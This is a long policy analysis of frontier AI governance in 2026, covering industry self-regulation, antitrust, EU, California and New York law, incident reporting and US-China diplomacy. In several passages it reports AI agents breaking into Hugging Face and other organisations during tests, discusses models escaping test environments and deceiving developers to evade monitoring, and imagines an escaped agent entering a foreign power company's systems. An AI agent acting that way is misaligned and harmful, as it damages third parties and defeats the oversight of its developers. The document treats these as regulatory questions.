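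In a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, former US Treasury official Graham Steele argued that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. The cases above mostly support that claim. INPO operated alongside a federal regulator, and a federal regulator oversees FINRA. No public body enforced the Responsible Care codes, and they did not speed up pollution reduction.

Defenders of the industry's plan reply that technology moves faster than legislation, as Kupor argues, and that a voluntary scheme is available now, whereas the draft order for a supervised one has already failed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though it leaves questions unanswered.

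Both replies justify starting with a private body, but not stopping there. Speed is a good reason to let specialists write technical standards, but a legislature could then make those standards binding. Congress does roughly this for brokers, whose detailed rules come from FINRA. The danger is that a private body makes everyone feel that the problem is under control. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made this point about the Authority, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public worry.

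Developers of open-weight models can't monitor the people who download them, so a standard that required monitoring would in practice ban these models, even if unintentionally. A standard based on a model's capabilities before release would apply equally to open and closed models. It would arguably matter more for open ones, because their developers can't correct a mistake after release.

Leaving open-weight developers out of the first round avoids that fight for now, but it means they won't help the founders write rules that may later apply to them. Until those rules do apply, a criminal who can't get help from the founders' models can use an open one. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American private body can't make their developers join.

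### What does antitrust law let rivals agree on?

American antitrust law starts with the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

A common test for biological danger is usually lawful if each company decides for itself what to do with the results. Exchanging warnings about jailbreaks is also usually lawful if companies leave out prices and product plans. An agreement not to do business with companies that refuse the test is legally riskier because it can shut out a competitor. An agreement to delay new models or develop them more slowly is the riskiest because it looks very much like limiting output.

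Good intentions do little to protect competitors from US antitrust law when they agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. The court reasoned that if Congress wants less competition in an industry, Congress has to say so. AI companies that agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

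Cooperation in the name of safety can also slow progress, because companies that agree not to get ahead of each other lose a reason to do better. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to work together on pollution controls and share their patents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay the controls, and they settled without admitting it.

Amodei's essay of 12 September raised all these questions at once. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the plan. The leading developers would give outside evaluators permanent access, adopt common safety standards and accept "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The US government would help them coordinate, which would include waivers from antitrust law. Internationally, Amodei set out four possible agreements, from the most feasible to the least:

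1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves
4. a general slowdown or pause in AI development

Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks and said it did not mean stopping. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

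Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. That is true of much of the plan, because antitrust law on agreements doesn't apply to decisions a company makes alone. A company can slow its own work or give evaluators access whenever it likes, and Anthropic did the latter without waiting for anyone. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. An agreed limit would solve that problem, though it is the part of the plan that most needs an exemption.

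Altman pointed out that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, so a common standard that requires them would slow every company somewhat without the companies agreeing on a speed. Courts would probably view such a standard more favorably than a direct cap on speed, as long as its requirements served safety and companies outside the standards body could meet them too.

The President's encouragement to meet and set standards does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940 because only Congress could grant the immunity they claimed. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement, but the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't prevent a competitor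 from suing for three times its losses. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Gomez objects that the rules for such an important technology shouldn't come from a small group of companies "behind an antitrust waiver". But a waiver could be narrow and cover only limits that a public agency had approved and could withdraw. Brokers have similar protection, since courts have held that securities law can displace antitrust law where the SEC actively supervises the conduct. A public supervisor would therefore have given the AI companies protection from antitrust law as well as enforcement, and they lost the prospect of both when the draft executive order stalled.

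A slowdown is at least as difficult politically as it is legally. Trump dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", and Huang called such predictions irresponsible. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the necessary coordination between companies and governments is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" at present. For now, the most the three companies can safely do together is probably to agree on what careful development involves and let the work it requires slow each of them down.

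### Could a stock exchange do the job?

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that want patient investors, has proposed a different way to enforce standards. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (1 December 2026) reported that the exchange's proposals would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them.

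Exchanges already have several of the powers that the Standards Authority lacks. An exchange is a self-regulatory organisation under the SEC, which must approve rules like these before they take effect. A company that lists its shares agrees to follow the exchange's rules, and the exchange can delist it if it doesn't. The public would also see a report every year, whereas most of what outside testers learn about AI models stays private.

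But companies can choose where to list, and very few have chosen the Long-Term Stock Exchange. A company that disliked the examination could list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq instead. The rules would cover most large AI companies only if those exchanges copied them or the SEC required them on all US exchanges. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026. Investors could therefore still ask for such an examination as a condition of buying. The rules would not cover private developers or most Chinese ones.

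## When does the law make cooperation compulsory?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that turn some of AI companies' earlier voluntary promises into duties, mainly to have a safety framework and to report serious incidents. A developer can avoid the EU's AI Act only by giving up its customers in the 27 member countries. The EU can impose large fines under the Act but had not yet fined an AI developer by early December 2026. The fines in California and New York are tiny compared with what a frontier developer earns, and California's definition of a reportable incident probably excludes most of what went wrong in 2026.

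### Europe's code of practice

In co-regulation, a law sets duties and industry helps write the details. The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as biological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, specifies which tests to run and what a safety framework must contain, details that the Act leaves out.

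The Commission published the code in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The companies could therefore argue for changes but did not have the final word, which they would have in the planned Standards Authority.

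Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every maker of general-purpose models. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would cover about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to adjust it.

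A company that follows the safety chapter has to:

- approve a safety framework at least two weeks before release, and send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it
- define measurable tiers of risk, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far
- assess each model before release, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable
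- send the AI Office a report on the model before release
- give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them

Most of the frameworks published after the Seoul summit lacked the measurable tiers that the code requires. The code also protects outside evaluators. A company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings in good faith, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But each company still chooses its own tiers and decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. Companies have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

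### Who signed, and what they got for it

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies have to prove it in some other way. The European Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. That makes the regulator more predictable, which probably matters more to a large company than the reduced paperwork.

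The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

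A company can sign the EU's code of practice without showing outsiders much evidence that it manages risks well. Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute gave its safety framework an F a year later. Mistral may still be complying with the code. It may have sent the AI Office documents that it hasn't published, and the safety chapter may not apply to it, since that chapter covers only companies that have a model with systemic risk.

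### What the AI Office has done so far

The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company can also be fined just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

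This timetable still applies after a 2026 amendment to the Act. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties depend on how an AI system is used and are in a different part of the Act from the rules for makers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. More companies received requests than have signed the code, so refusing to sign probably didn't prevent a developer from receiving one. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most advanced models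 had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office has asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

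The Act exempts research, and several lawyers doubt that it applies to incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code gives the Commission some support, because its signatories, including both companies, accept that risk management includes a model's development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains, so a court may have to decide how far the exemption goes. If it covers everything a company does before release, the Act won't apply at some of the times when a model is most dangerous.

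The AI Office is also short of people. In July it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its safety team, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 in that team alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the whole office, but the EU has to agree its 2027 budget first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for early use of the new powers, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and with so few staff it has little choice.

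### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risks and of how far outsiders helped assess them. Every three months or so, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

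California lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, then penalizes them for breaking their own rules. The criminologist John Braithwaite called this approach "enforced self-regulation" in 1982. Developers must keep their promises, but those promises can be weak. A company could still delete its capability thresholds, as xAI did in 2025, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

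New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text is closer to California's law, though it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature originally proposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that negotiations cut these fines by 90%. The negotiations also removed a requirement to publish the safety plan before releasing a model.

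| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply to** | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **Enforceable from** | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **What companies publish** | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Framework, and a report with each new model | Safety plan and transparency reports |
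| **Who receives incident reports** | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline for reports** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

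SB 53 requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but its section on fines covers only large developers.

### Which incidents must companies report?

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

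California's list is much narrower. An incident counts if it involves:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe, which means that a model contributed to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways such as helping to make a weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception

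The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so California's law would cover it only if the agents' conduct met the deception clause. It fits the EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began.

The European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, Gao reports. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

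Defining incidents narrowly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about trivial reports, but California's definition is so narrow that its officials may have very little to learn from. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first one is nearly empty after a year like 2026, the definition is the most likely reason.

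### What changes when a promise becomes a duty?

A law can increase the expected penalty in the testing game, *p* × *F*, by raising both the chance of detection (*p*) and the penalty (*F*). Regulators can demand documents that a company would never hand over by choice, and the company can't avoid the fine by leaving a voluntary group.

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could gain $30 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model two weeks early. California can fine it $1 million, so the developer would come out $29 million ahead even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million, so complying would be the better choice if the chance of detection were above 5%. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, that chance would have to be above 50%.

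The Commission has shown it will impose large fines on American technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Soares reports. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Such threats may lower the fines that developers expect to pay.

With reporting duties, the fine is often the smallest part of the penalty. If reporting an incident in New York would cost a developer $5 million in lost business, a first fine of at most $1 million would never be enough alone to make it report. But if customers and courts would punish a cover-up with a further $49 million in losses, an exposed cover-up would cost $50 million with the fine, and reporting would be cheaper once the chance of exposure was above 10%. The duty matters here mainly because it makes silence a violation, which gives customers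 and courts a clearer reason to punish it.

Employees are probably the most likely source of exposure. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who saw an agent escape might not be covered. The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool open to anyone who works with a developer.

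### Older laws fill some of the gaps

Governments can also act against AI companies under laws that aren't specific to AI. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That argument doesn't depend on whether the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI and was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law.

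No court has ruled on California's allegations, and the FTC's inquiry isn't a finding that either company broke the law. Both cases still put pressure on developers, because investigators can compel them to hand over internal records. But general laws are mostly enforced after something has gone wrong, and they give developers little idea in advance of which precautions would be enough, whereas the EU code at least lists some.

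### Can Washington override the states?

A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal state laws, though Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

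New York still finalised its law three months after the order, but the possibility of a federal override gives developers a reason to put off expensive changes. California's lawmakers planned for an override, so SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. The state may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York's new office can also accept federal standards for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

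### The case against overlapping rules

Developers complain that they have to satisfy several governments at once. Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model and that this caused a death, and suppose all three laws apply. The company has to report to New York by 4 March, to the EU by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If the model could cause another death, the company also has to warn a suitable public safety agency by 2 March. Writing these reports takes up the time of the people who understand the failure well enough to describe it, who are the same people who should be stopping it.

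In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California adopted only a small part of this proposal, letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of the state's. It had good reason to refuse the rest, because signing an agreement is weak evidence that a company complies with it.

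A shared form would remove much of the duplication without weakening anyone's rules. California's report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU's first report covers the dates, the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the company's response. A developer that had written the EU report could complete California's by adding a few sentences. American agencies have the same problem with duplicate reports of cyberattacks. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted dozens of separate federal reporting duties and recommended a common form.

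Even with a common form, a company's lawyers would have to check each event against three definitions of a reportable incident. But that is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. So far the rules mostly require similar things at different times. The complaint would be stronger if they contradicted each other, for example if one government required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

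## What have states agreed among themselves?

Most governments with an interest in AI have signed at least one statement about its risks, but few have accepted any obligation. Their agreements range from non-binding summit declarations to a Council of Europe treaty with broad exemptions for security and research. The United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This diplomacy has somewhat influenced laws and what companies publish, but there is no good evidence that it has made a state or a company give up anything it wanted to do.

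### Summit declarations

A summit declaration is a political promise that no court can enforce and a new government can ignore. The main declarations from the four AI summits attracted different groups of countries:

| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
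| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the Seoul meeting but didn't sign the agreement.

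The Paris summit produced no such thresholds. The French hosts had moved the focus to investment, jobs and the environment, and the final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and neglected national security.

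The New Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and its initiatives are voluntary. The United States endorsed it, even though the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. About three times as many countries and organisations signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley Park, but they committed to less on dangerous models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of agreement about risk. Governments did not produce the thresholds promised in Seoul, which are a better test of agreement.

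Companies also made promises at the summits, including commitments in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The Bletchley Park summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Can scientists give governments a common picture?

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, since they are unlikely to agree on rules if they disagree about the facts. It makes no policy recommendations. Governments nominated advisers to its writers, but the writers decide what goes into it. Even so, Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

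The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel of its own. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings, the panel's first report, in July, said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no recommendations either, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Some academics argued in Tech Policy Press that the report still did not establish the panel's independence.

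Bengio and Ressa presented the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and are more worried about being left behind. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The other 191 countries have little direct control over frontier development, whatever they agree among themselves.

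The dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will be able to handle tasks roughly three to six times as large by that meeting.

These reports provide some of the better evidence that international work on AI has influenced a state. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July noted that Chinese AI law now contains the reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), and said these categories were also shaping how China tracks such risks. Some of the same expertise has gone into European rules, because Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. But countries that share categories don't necessarily take the same precautions, and the participants disagreed about how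 seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's leadership. That October its leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as testing models and reporting their limitations. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire to show what companies were doing to follow the code.

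The questions cover seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- reporting publicly on models
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-made content
- research on safety
- work that benefits people and society

The OECD publishes companies' answers but doesn't check whether they are true. Companies don't have to take part, and they face no penalty for vague answers.

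Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An OECD analysis of their answers, published in September 2025, found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society. Few organisations apart from some large firms used watermarks or similar tools to show where content came from. The analysis is useful for comparing what companies say about themselves, because they all answered the same questions. It can't show that a company does what it says. Nor can it show that the questionnaire changed what a company does, since a developer that already has a safety framework can copy much of its answer from there.

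The G7 countries updated the questionnaire in May 2026, and its supporters are encouraging companies to adopt the OECD's common system for classifying incidents. But Brookings notes that when the G7 leaders met in Évian a month later, their final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process. If the governments that created the questionnaire pay it so little attention, companies have less reason to answer it carefully.

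### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden, were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed.

Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a public authority uses AI to refuse someone a benefit and this seriously affects their rights, that person should get enough information to challenge the decision. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses.

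The exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier AI:

- **National security:** countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law.
- **Defence:** the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all.
- **Research:** systems still in development are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
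- **Companies:** each country must address the risks from private firms, but can choose whether to apply the treaty's own obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures".

It is unclear whether the research exemption would cover the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the same is true under the EU's AI Act.

Signing the treaty commits a country to very little until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory ratified it in the first year, and China hasn't signed it. Even in force, the treaty relies on countries' own reports and regular meetings between them, and it sets no fines. The EU already has a stricter law, so the treaty would matter most in countries with weak rules of their own, if they joined.

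### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

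Official talks then stopped for two years. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held the first dialogue under Trump that September, even though he was rejecting guardrails in public.

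Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of what they had agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House's list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's. The lists agree on the main points but not on what to call the technology:

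| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | Calls it "AI" throughout |
| **Dialogue** | On risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The difference over the name may be trivial, but it suggests that agreeing on a joint text about anything harder would take a lot of work. Neither list defines "incident", and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

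Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the American and Chinese accounts differed in substance. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general appeal to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentions no military agreement, and Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

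Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would stop a drone from choosing and attacking a single vehicle on its own, but the second might not. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Until the two governments put this agreement in writing too, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as a report of a conversation than as a rule.

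There is little sign that the talks have changed either country's policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned during his visit that regulation could hamper innovation.

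The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into the computers of a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but someone would first have to find out what happened, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in.

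A channel also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two sides should get used to talking before a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' approval will produce only a channel unless each side has agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) were more positive, and thought regular contact between officials could make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents.

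### China's own organisation

China also wants to lead a new international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to help poorer countries build and use AI, in contrast to an exclusive Western club.

That offer matches what most governments asked for in the UN consultations. But participants in the Brookings discussion saw few clear commitments in it. No Western country and few African countries had signed. Some participants thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. The organisation therefore looks more like a means of spreading AI and Chinese influence than of controlling AI's risks.

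The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several participants worried that the two groups would split the discussion of AI governance into rival camps. Chinese commentators already see the talks with Washington in terms of rivalry. According to Asia Times, they say the Trump administration asked for the talks because it fears that China is winning.

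### Will it take a disaster?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that better summits won't end the deadlock. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. Other countries depend on American or Chinese technology and fear losing access to it. Rapid progress may therefore come only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, has made doing nothing unacceptable.

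The paper's precedents include the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl, after which states agreed new safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international rules for banks. Chernobyl illustrates the paper's main advice to prepare the response in advance. States adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

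For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments and companies to prepare:

- draft treaties that states could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks
- AI safety institutes with a formal role and budget for crises, and set conditions for using emergency powers
- technical means of intervening, such as procedures for shutting down a model or distributing a fix
- private channels between diplomats and between experts
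- better exchange of information between companies and governments
- a plan for explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic

These are sensible precautions whether or not the theory is right. The new US-China channel already fits one of them.

The theory itself is weaker. Researchers who start from successful agreements and look for the crisis before each one will miss the crises that led to no agreement. The paper acknowledges that crises don't reliably produce good rules and treats Covid-19 as a cautionary tale. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States did not join them. States have also agreed on important rules without waiting for a disaster, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons.

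A crisis could also drive rivals apart. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American city, the US government might well respond with sanctions instead of a treaty. And some of the disasters people fear from AI would be so severe that nobody could learn from them afterward.

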